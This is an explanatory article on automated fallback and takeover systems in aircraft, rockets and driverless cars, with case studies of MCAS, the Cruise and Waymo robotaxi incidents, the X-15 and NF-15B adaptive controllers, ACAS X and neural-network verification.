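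Even a simple backup can depend on the system it is supposed to back up. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, two computers managed the fuel and both had known faults. The aircraft used the one rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer passed on this alarm only if both fuel computers had failed completely. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

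A backup should differ from the main controller so that the two are less likely to fail in the same situations. In some designs, this could favour a learned backup, because a network may fail in different situations from a main controller that follows written rules. If the main controller is itself a network, a programmed backup is safer, because a second network trained on the same data will probably share many of the first one's weaknesses.

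### Does any fallback beat certain disaster?

Regulators certified Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than airliner systems, partly because the people on board would probably die without it. The same reasoning seems to allow learned systems. If the alternative is certain death, a network that saves half of the people is far better than nothing, and showing that it can do so doesn't require three billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993, writing that human surgeons fail often enough for a moderately dependable robot to reduce the risk in many cases.

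The weak point in this argument is the time when there is no emergency. Littlewood and Rushby give a formula for the risk of a protection system that includes false takeovers. For a single fallback it simplifies to:

risk per hour = *d* × *q* × *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Here *d* is the number of demands per hour, *q* is the chance that the fallback fails on a demand, and *c*₁ is the harm done by an unprevented disaster. The number of false takeovers per hour is *f*, and *c*₂ is the average harm each one does. Without a fallback, the risk would be *d* × *c*₁, so the fallback reduces risk only if:

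*f* × *c*₂ < *d* × (1 − *q*) × *c*₁

When emergencies are rare, *d* is tiny and so is the benefit on the right-hand side. The harm from false takeovers on the left does not shrink with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a real emergency happens once in a million hours and is always fatal without a fallback, and that 2 per cent of false takeovers cause an equally bad crash. Two fallbacks might then compare as follows:

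| Per million hours | Skilled rescuer, poor trigger | Mediocre rescuer, good trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Success in real emergencies | 99% | 50% |
| False takeovers | 100 | 0.1 |
| Crashes prevented | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Crashes caused | 2 | 0.002 |
| Overall effect | About 1 more crash | About 0.5 fewer crashes |

The fallback that flies much better does more harm than good, while the mediocre one halves the number of crashes. This extends the calculation for false takeovers by ground-collision systems. The resulting standard is that the rescue can be imperfect as long as the trigger is very reliable or a false takeover does very little harm.

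A good trigger is hard to build because it runs so many checks. If a camera system checks a driver once a second and wrongly detects a collapse in one check in a million, it will produce about 3,600 false alarms in a million hours, compared with one real emergency. In practice, errors would cluster, for example when a driver wears unusual glasses, so there would be fewer separate takeovers, but the same drivers would keep having them. Requiring the checks to agree for several seconds, or warning the driver first, removes many false alarms.

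Fortunately, every hour of normal operation tests whether the system takes over when it shouldn't. By the rule of three, showing that false takeovers happen no more than once in ten million hours requires 30 million hours without one. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in little more than a month. The 2,500 aircraft with Autoland would take 60 years if each flew 200 hours a year. It is therefore much easier for carmakers than for makers of light aircraft to show that false takeovers are rare.

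The disaster also has to be certain. The two pilots near Denver would very probably have landed safely by themselves, so a fallback with a 50 per cent success rate would have put them in great danger. A fallback can also endanger people on the ground. An aircraft with an unconscious pilot may come down in open country, while a fallback that steers it to an airport and then fails may bring it down near houses.

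When disaster is otherwise certain, a fallback that sometimes prevents it is better than nothing, but it may still be worse than another fallback. For example, a neural network that saves 60 per cent of aircraft would be a poor choice if a programmed system could save 95 per cent. Learned control has a stronger case in emergencies for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules, such as flying an aircraft after unforeseen damage to a wing.

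## How have programmed takeovers failed?

Engineers can trace and test a written rule, but the rule may still be wrong for the situation the machine is in. The dead man's switch at Waterfall failed by doing nothing. In three later cases a machine did respond, and its response caused an emergency or made one worse. The cases involve four kinds of failure, which often occur together:

- **False trigger:** the system intervenes although nothing is wrong.
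- **Wrong picture of the situation:** something has happened, but the system misidentifies it.
- **Unsafe "safe" state:** the system reaches the state its designers chose, but that state is dangerous in the circumstances.
- **Conflict with the human:** the machine works against a person who is trying to fly the aircraft or, say, reach a fire.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and tests showed that they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS was an aid to handling rather than an emergency fallback, but it could fail in the same ways as a programmed takeover because it moved the controls by itself when a measurement crossed a limit. Lion Air Flight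 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, both after MCAS activated wrongly. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the original rule:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted.
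2. It activated if either of two sensors showed too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The limit depended on speed.
3. It tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose, and moved it back once the angle fell below the limit.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

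Throughout the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS therefore kept activating, more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but they only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

The fourth step let MCAS move the stabiliser much further than a single activation could. A limit on each movement does not limit the total if the software can start again after every correction. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by ten units and the pilots take back nine. After 20 rounds, the stabiliser is 20 units out of position, twice as far as one activation could move it.

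#### One sensor was enough

Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor in the crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. The aircraft carried two sensors, but MCAS did not require them to agree, whereas a reactor trip needs two partial trips out of four.

Requiring both sensors to read high would have made false triggers much rarer, although ice or a maintenance mistake could still affect both. One sensor stuck at a low reading would then disable MCAS, but that would usually be a small loss, because the pilots would still have a working aircraft, though it would pitch up more readily at high angles of attack.

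Auto GCAS switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, and a similar rule would have kept MCAS off when its sensors disagreed.

#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classed a wrong activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to notice and correct the problem. Its engineers tested that expectation in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. They did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off several other warnings.

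| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement | A stall warning shook the control column, and other alerts reported that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed |
| Pilots correct it at once by re-trimming | Crews did re-trim, and MCAS activated again five seconds later |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level |
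| Pilots follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither accident crew did so at the first activation |

Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Indonesian investigators said the pilots' manual and training had not mentioned MCAS, in a statement quoted in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

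These assumptions affected the design as well as the training. The NTSB explains that a hazard's class determines the safety requirements for the equipment. If Boeing had expected some crews to lose control, it would have had to put the hazard in a more serious class, and a single sensor would have been much harder to justify.

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same sensor fault. After the system had activated several times, the captain cut off power to the stabiliser's electric trim. He switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he cut it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand and landed safely, the only one of the three crews to overcome the fault.

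Explaining the fault to pilots did not solve the problem either. In November 2018 the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to leave the power cut off. Recorded data suggest that the Ethiopian crew cut it off four months later, but with the stabiliser still out of position. The power appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

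#### Would a learned system have avoided the crashes?

Nobody can rerun these flights, so whether a neural network would have done better is a matter of judgement. A network that received only the left sensor's reading would almost certainly have failed in the same way. One that also received the right sensor's reading, the airspeed and the pilots' inputs could probably have detected the fault, but only if its developers had included faulty sensors in its training. Boeing left them out of its simulator tests of pilots, so it might have left them out of a training set too.

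Simple changes to the rules would very probably have prevented these failures. On all three flights the sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees or more, so requiring them to agree within a few degrees would have kept MCAS from activating. The pilots would still have faced confusing warnings, but the aircraft would have stayed in trim. Limiting MCAS to one activation per high reading would also have stopped it from restarting after each time the pilots corrected the trim. By September 2019 Boeing had developed a software update with more layers of protection, according to the NTSB.

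### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped with her underneath, then drove toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two outside investigations that Cruise commissioned, a legal one and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. Their admissions about the car's mistakes are therefore more credible than their excuses.

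The woman was crossing against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the car's lane while it speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
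| −2.0 | The car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends a command to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classes the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel triggers an order to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

#### What the car got wrong

A learned model predicted that the woman would be out of the car's lane by the time the car arrived, so the car accelerated. She did leave the lane, but when she came back, the car's extra speed meant it needed more distance to stop. A car at 18 mph needs nearly twice the braking distance of one at 13.5 mph. The car had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but its software did not account for a collision between them. Exponent found that the car would not have hit her if it had braked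 as soon as she re-entered the lane.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's finding that, after the impact, the car incorrectly determined where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. She was too close for the car's laser sensors to detect properly. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

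#### What its designers told it to do

The car dragged the woman because its designers had chosen to make it pull over after some collisions without first asking anyone. Without that choice, its mistake about what had happened might not have led to the dragging. The car began moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected to its cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

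Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and described this response as the defect. NHTSA quotes the company as saying that the collision software could make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a safe state, or "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

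A simple comparison indicates how sure a car should be before it moves after a collision. Let *q* be the chance that somebody is under the car or against it, and *w* the chance that waiting for a remote check leads to another crash. If both would cause equally serious injuries, moving at once is safer only if:

*q* < *w*

Suppose that a one-minute wait on a 25 mph street leads to a serious injury one time in 10,000. The car should then move only if it is more than 99.99 per cent sure that nobody is there. It could hardly be that sure just after hitting something it had failed to identify. Waiting is more dangerous on a fast motorway (*w* is higher), so moving is easier to justify.

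#### Rules or perception?

The car in the Cruise case used both written rules and learning, so the case does not compare one with the other. The car's most cautious step before the impact was to brake for an unidentified obstacle in case it was a person. After the impact, that possibility no longer affected its behaviour. A written rule could have required the car, after hitting something that might be a person, to stay still until a human had checked.

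That rule would very likely have prevented the dragging despite all the car's perception errors, though not the first impact. Better sensing might have prevented both, for instance by tracking the woman after the Nissan hit her. A learned decision-maker might have recognised her legs in the camera image, but few real recordings exist of people trapped under cars, so its developers would have had to rely mainly on simulation. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

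Koopman suspects that criticism of stalled robotaxis encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of traffic quickly. Waiting for a human is safer after a collision, but it can also cause harm.

### Waymo cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, another robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car could also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The company had added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

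Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but staff could not keep up with a sharp rise in requests, and cars waited where they were, often in traffic. The fullest public account is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with the state regulator. It cites Waymo's disclosure that 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. Some reports mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. The car eventually drove on after 96 per cent of the stoppages, but up to 64 ended with someone retrieving the car.

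#### From a short wait to a blocked city

A brief wait at a dark junction is sensible for one car but becomes a problem when hundreds of cars wait for the same few people, as a small model shows.

Suppose that 800 cars share ten remote operators, each of whom answers one request a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for four hours between requests. In a power cut, it drives for only 20 minutes. Once there are more requests than staff can answer, the average wait settles at:

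wait = number of cars ÷ requests answered per minute − driving time between requests

| Invented example | Driving time between requests | Requests answered per minute, at most | Average wait | Cars waiting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 240 minutes | 10 | About 1 minute | About 3 |
| Power cut | 20 minutes | 10 | 60 minutes | 600 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 minutes | 20 | 20 minutes | 400 |
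| Power cut, fewer requests | 160 minutes | 10 | About 1 minute | About 5 |

In this example, doubling the staff still leaves half the cars stationary, while a rule that makes the cars request help one-eighth as often almost eliminates the queue. The real figures remain unknown. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told city officials in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. But SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo declined to tell the officials how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

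Human drivers also hesitate at dark junctions, but not all in the same way. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman told Yoshida that identical computer drivers lack this independence, so one weakness can affect the whole fleet. If 1,000 human drivers each independently have a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck, about 20 will be stuck at a time, and almost never more than 40. If 1,000 cars run the same software and it gets stuck in 2 per cent of situations, they may all drive normally until one of those situations occurs across the whole city, and then all get stuck at once.

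A flaw in a fleet's fallback can lead to a common-cause failure, like those that can disable a main system and its backup together. Such a flaw can create hundreds of obstacles, rather than the one that usually results when a car stops in its lane for an unresponsive driver.

#### What the stoppages did to emergency services

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Records from the fire department identify three cases in which Waymo cars hindered its work:

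- At the burning substation, a Waymo car blocked traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews.
- A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another car blocked a street near a fire. City staff had already sent the company a message to avoid the area, and a dispatcher who rang to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo suspended its taxi service at 5:55 p.m., but the stalled cars remained on the streets, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

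The city acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut. It also considers its counts too low, because staff were too busy with the emergency to log everything.

Waymo apologised and changed its rules. It gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out, and told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. At the hearing, it would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software.

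A more capable learned driver would probably have asked for help less often, since most of the cars' crossings evidently didn't need a long wait. But it would have run on every car in the fleet, so the next unfamiliar event could still have stopped them all. Whatever drives the cars, a fleet needs a limit on how many can wait in traffic at once. Cars could pull over before asking for help, or the company could take some off the road when the queue for help reaches a set length. Tests of a single car wouldn't reveal a fleet-wide stop or a backlog of requests, so developers have to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff together.

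### Automated cars in the way of responders

The power cut was unusual, but driverless cars had often obstructed emergency services before it. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported that the fire department had logged about 50 cases of interference by driverless cars that year. Some cars stopped in the path of emergency vehicles, and others drove into places where firefighters were working.

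On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency", a flaw that can make a car dangerous even when every part works as designed. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

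The letter gave no count of incidents or distance driven, so it does not show how often such interference happens. Shepardson (2026) noted in *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* that the letter also did not name any companies or incidents. Shepardson mentions a case that local media reported in Dallas, where a Waymo car partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning block of flats.

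In November 2026, days after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. During the power cut, by contrast, the cars had stood still when they should have moved, so neither "stop if unsure" nor "keep going" would work as a general rule.

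The conflict in these cases is with people outside the car. A pilot can press a disconnect button, but firefighters facing an empty car have to try several methods in turn. According to SFMTA, they first use hand signals, then call the company through the car's speaker and microphone, then ask remote staff to move the car. If all of these fail, the company may release the car so that firefighters can drive it away.

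Learned systems will probably recognise an officer's gestures or a hose across the road better than systems that rely on written descriptions of every possible scene. Getting a car out of the way quickly also depends on procedures that don't involve machine learning. From 1 July 2026, California law requires operators of driverless cars to staff a phone line that connects responders to a person within 30 seconds. A physical control that let firefighters move a stalled car without calling anyone would work even if the phone network failed.

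## What have learned and adaptive controllers shown in emergencies?

Unlike the failures described so far, damage can change how a machine responds to its controls. NASA's modified F-15 fighter, for example, has a movable tail surface on each side, called a stabilator, and uses the pair for both pitch and roll. If one freezes, pulling back on the stick raises the nose with half the usual force and also makes the aircraft roll faster than it pitches. An autopilot designed for an undamaged tail would start a roll every time it commanded a climb.

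Engineers can write a rule for a frozen stabilator, but not for every combination of faults. If an aircraft had 200 parts that could each fail in five ways, there would be 1,000 single faults, about 500,000 pairs and 164 million sets of three. A controller that learns or adapts might handle these faults without a rule for each combination. It could adjust itself in flight when the aircraft stops responding as expected (online adaptation), or train beforehand on many simulated emergencies.

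### The X-15

Engineers have flown adaptive controllers since the late 1950s. The most demanding early test was on the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It reached 6.7 times the speed of sound and heights above 350,000 feet. At the top of a flight, the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to have any effect, but minutes later, on the way down, a small movement of them could turn the aircraft sharply.

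One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. In simplified form, it moved the tail according to this rule:

tail movement = gain × (rotation rate the pilot wants − measured rotation rate)

The gain sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If it is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, the tail overcorrects repeatedly and the aircraft oscillates. The MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to tremble slightly, the first sign of instability, and lowered it whenever the trembling exceeded a set size. Its designers therefore didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately in advance. They wrote the adjustment rule themselves and used no neural network.

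NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews all 65 flights with the adaptive controller. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s in most phases of flight, but it did better in thin air. During re-entry, it damped out the aircraft's swings before the air loads built up, while the fixed system often left some of them for the pilot to correct. In a simulator, the adaptive controller kept the aircraft flyable after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that pilots could not control it unaided.

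The method used trembling to measure stability, and this measure was often wrong. Electrical noise, turbulence and sharp movements of the stick could all push the gain down when the pilot needed it high. Looseness in the mechanical linkages hid the trembling during re-entry and left the gain too high. The tail surfaces also could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. When the controller commanded faster movement, the tail lagged behind, and the lag could sustain an oscillation. Because pitch and roll shared the same surfaces, a large pitch command could leave no control for roll. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

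#### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timeline of the flight that killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of automatic damping in pitch and roll. The aircraft slowly drifted sideways. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, and his later control movements suggest he was reading it as if it were in normal mode.

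Almost four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it after three turns, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 started to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces from one limit to the other at full speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

The electrical fault set off the accident, and several human decisions made it worse. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground controllers had aborted the mission when they saw signs of malfunction. He was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation. But according to the same account, the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and the designers had allowed a failure in the adaptive system to interfere with the pilot's control. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014),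 in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only fatal one involving a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky are more optimistic in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, but a modern adaptive controller, which accounted for the limits on the tail's movement and had a mathematical proof of stability, completed the flight. They conclude that modern controllers would have flown every X-15 mission safely.

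This claim goes further than the simulation supports. The researchers worked from the radio transcript, had to choose a fault that would produce similar behaviour, and could not reproduce the recovery from the spin. Their controller's equations also include a term for lost control effectiveness, so the controller was tested on the kind of fault it was built for. The result shows that a better adaptive design can handle that fault, but the real X-15 also had corrupted instruments and a confused pilot.

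A pencil-and-paper method that predates the X-15 reveals the oscillation, but Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's reanalysis, said that designers who relied only on simulation "may not have found this case" (NASA, 2015).

### A neural network on a damaged F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested whether a neural network could restore normal handling after a failure. Its F-15 already had a controller that compared the aircraft's response with an ideal response and corrected the difference. The network added a further correction, a weighted sum of inputs such as rotation rates:

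correction = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Software updated the network's weights 80 times a second while the errors were large. The network had no information on what had failed and no prior training on the fault. To keep it from adjusting to every small error, engineers set "dead zones", ranges of small errors in which it would not learn. They also capped the weights.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe the test. The left stabilator was healthy, but software held it still, either in its normal position for level flight or two or four degrees away from it. Two pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for holding position precisely. Their ratings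 with the frozen stabilator were:

| Stabilator frozen | Pilot | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| In its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

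The project aimed to improve the aircraft's rating by one of the scale's three levels. A rating of 7 means that a pilot cannot do the task adequately with tolerable effort. Pilot A found the aircraft slightly better in one case, and pilot B found it worse in all three. In two of the cases, pilot B got into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking.

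The network made the aircraft respond faster in pitch and, in one case, cut the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. But one of its weights also fed roll movements into the pitch controls, which made the roll response strange. A larger value for a second weight would have cancelled this effect, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was rocking. Smaller dead zones would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to errors that don't matter.

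The table also shows how quickly a person can adapt. Pilot A improved from 5 to 3 without the network's help, just by flying the damaged aircraft a second time. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had begun, without realizing it, to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This left less for the network to improve and changed the errors it was learning from. An unconscious pilot would not do this, so the result might be better or worse in a real emergency takeover.

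NASA also tested a different failure, in which software made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In this test the network did improve the stability margins, according to Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. Bosworth noted in a later summary that the challenge was milder than planned because the real aircraft was more stable than the model of it, and that the safety system disengaged the experiment only after very aggressive stick movements. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, from a follow-up project by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that the earlier flights showed promise for destabilising damage but little or no benefit for failed control surfaces.

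These tests were small, with two pilots, but unlike most later studies, they took place in a real aircraft and made the comparison with a good conventional controller that had to cope with the same fault.

### Adaptation with a short leash

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, carries a much more cautious descendant of the X-15's controller. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain that a conventional controller steers the rocket and the adaptive part only multiplies its commands by a factor *k*. Leaving out some filtering, the factor is:

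*k* = 1 + *a* × (steering error) − *b* × (rapid oscillation)

The constants *a* and *b* are fixed, while *k* rises if the rocket responds too slowly and falls if the commands start to oscillate rapidly. Otherwise, *k* returns to 1 and control returns to the conventional controller. This system is supposed to do almost nothing on a normal flight, whereas the X-15 system searched for the edge of instability all the time.

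An early version kept *k* between 0.5 and 2. Engineers commonly design a rocket's conventional controller to stay stable even if its gain halves or doubles, so a wrong adjustment within these limits should not by itself make the rocket unstable. Because *k* can change quickly, NASA checked separately whether changes within the limits could cause trouble.

In simulations, the adaptive part nearly doubled the stability margins. NASA also tested it on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket through about 100 simulated launches, some with deliberately extreme conditions. On the rocket's first flight, on 16 November 2022, *k* stayed within 10 per cent of 1, apart from a larger change in one axis as the boosters burned out. Nothing went seriously wrong, so the flight is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm. The evidence that it would save a failing rocket comes only from the simulations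 and the F/A-18 tests.

### ACAS X: rules that a computer works out

Engineers can also write a model and have a computer derive the rules from it before the flight. ACAS X, the successor to the airliner collision-warning system TCAS, works this way. Its designers specified the probabilities of likely aircraft movements and assigned a penalty to each bad outcome. A near-collision carries a very large penalty, while an alert carries a small one because it may be unnecessary.

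The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each situation and each possible piece of advice, it calculates:

expected cost = immediate cost + average of the lowest expected costs in the situations that could come next

The average weights each possible next situation by its probability. The results go into a large table, and in flight the system looks up the advice with the lowest penalty. Because sensors are imprecise, it averages over the other aircraft's possible positions.

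This calculation determines when to intervene, whereas the designers of Auto GCAS had to work that out from the geometry of the escape. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. Alerting now would leave a collision risk of one in 10,000, so the expected penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. Alerting ten seconds later would leave a risk of five in 10,000, for an expected penalty of 5 + 1 = 6, but the alert may be unnecessary by then. If *p* is the chance that the other aircraft is still a threat, the expected penalty of waiting is 6*p*, so waiting is better when *p* is below one in three.

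ACAS X falls between a programmed system and a learned one because engineers did not write the entries in its table but can read and dispute the assumptions behind them. It can still give bad advice if the model or the penalties are wrong. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved mathematically which advice is safe in which positions, and found cases where a version of ACAS X then in development advised something else.

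#### Compressing the table into networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table, and together the networks needed less than three megabytes. Because the networks learned from the table and not from real encounters, developers could compare their output with the table at as many points as they liked.

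A network might still do something unexpected between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by proving properties for whole ranges of inputs. Each network has 300 artificial neurons of a type that outputs either zero or its input unchanged. Once the program knows which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try, so the program considers both options for a neuron only when it has to. It looks for any input that would break the property. If it proves there is none, the property holds for every input in the range, including untested ones.

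| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never prefers "no turn" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for the one network checked |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer within the time limit |
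| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was weak left, the advice is weak left or no turn | False: the program found a counterexample |

The last result is as useful as the proofs because it gives developers a specific mistake to correct. In this case, engineers who cannot trace a network's rules to requirements can still prove directly that the network meets some of them.

The proofs cover single pieces of advice. They do not show that a drone following a whole sequence of advice will avoid a collision, or that its sensors will report the other aircraft correctly. The task also suits this kind of proof unusually well, because each network has only five inputs, such as distance and speed, and an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers. Nobody can define "a person under the car" that way using the pixels of a camera image.

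### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a computer tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts a network to earn a higher reward. Several studies from 2026 apply this method to emergencies that conventional controllers have difficulty handling.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) describes a network trained to recover a simulated F-18 from a flat spin, in which the aircraft turns like a disc while falling almost vertically. At the start of the test, the aircraft is falling at about 63 metres per second and turning about once every four seconds. It stays in the spin for 30 seconds before the network takes control.

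Training ran for 6,000 attempts of up to 200 seconds each, or as much as two weeks of simulated flying. At first the reward penalised rotation. Once the rotation slowed to about 10 degrees per second, the network also earned reward for reaching the right angle to the airflow. The trained network stopped the spin and stabilised the aircraft, including from starting conditions not used in training. Sayyed and colleagues compared it with a sliding-mode controller, a conventional design that pushes the aircraft firmly back whenever it leaves a chosen path, and judged the network's performance satisfactory.

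A satisfactory recovery does not show how often the network would succeed, and comparing it with a conventional controller is fair only if designers tuned that controller for the same spin with similar effort. The reward also has no term for height, and altitude is not among the network's inputs, although a pilot in a spin mostly needs to know whether the aircraft will recover before it hits the ground. Training did favour quick progress because later rewards counted for less, but a reward one second away counted for only 37 per cent of its value, and one five seconds away for less than 1 per cent. Such training does little to encourage a recovery that goes worse in the first second but loses less height overall.

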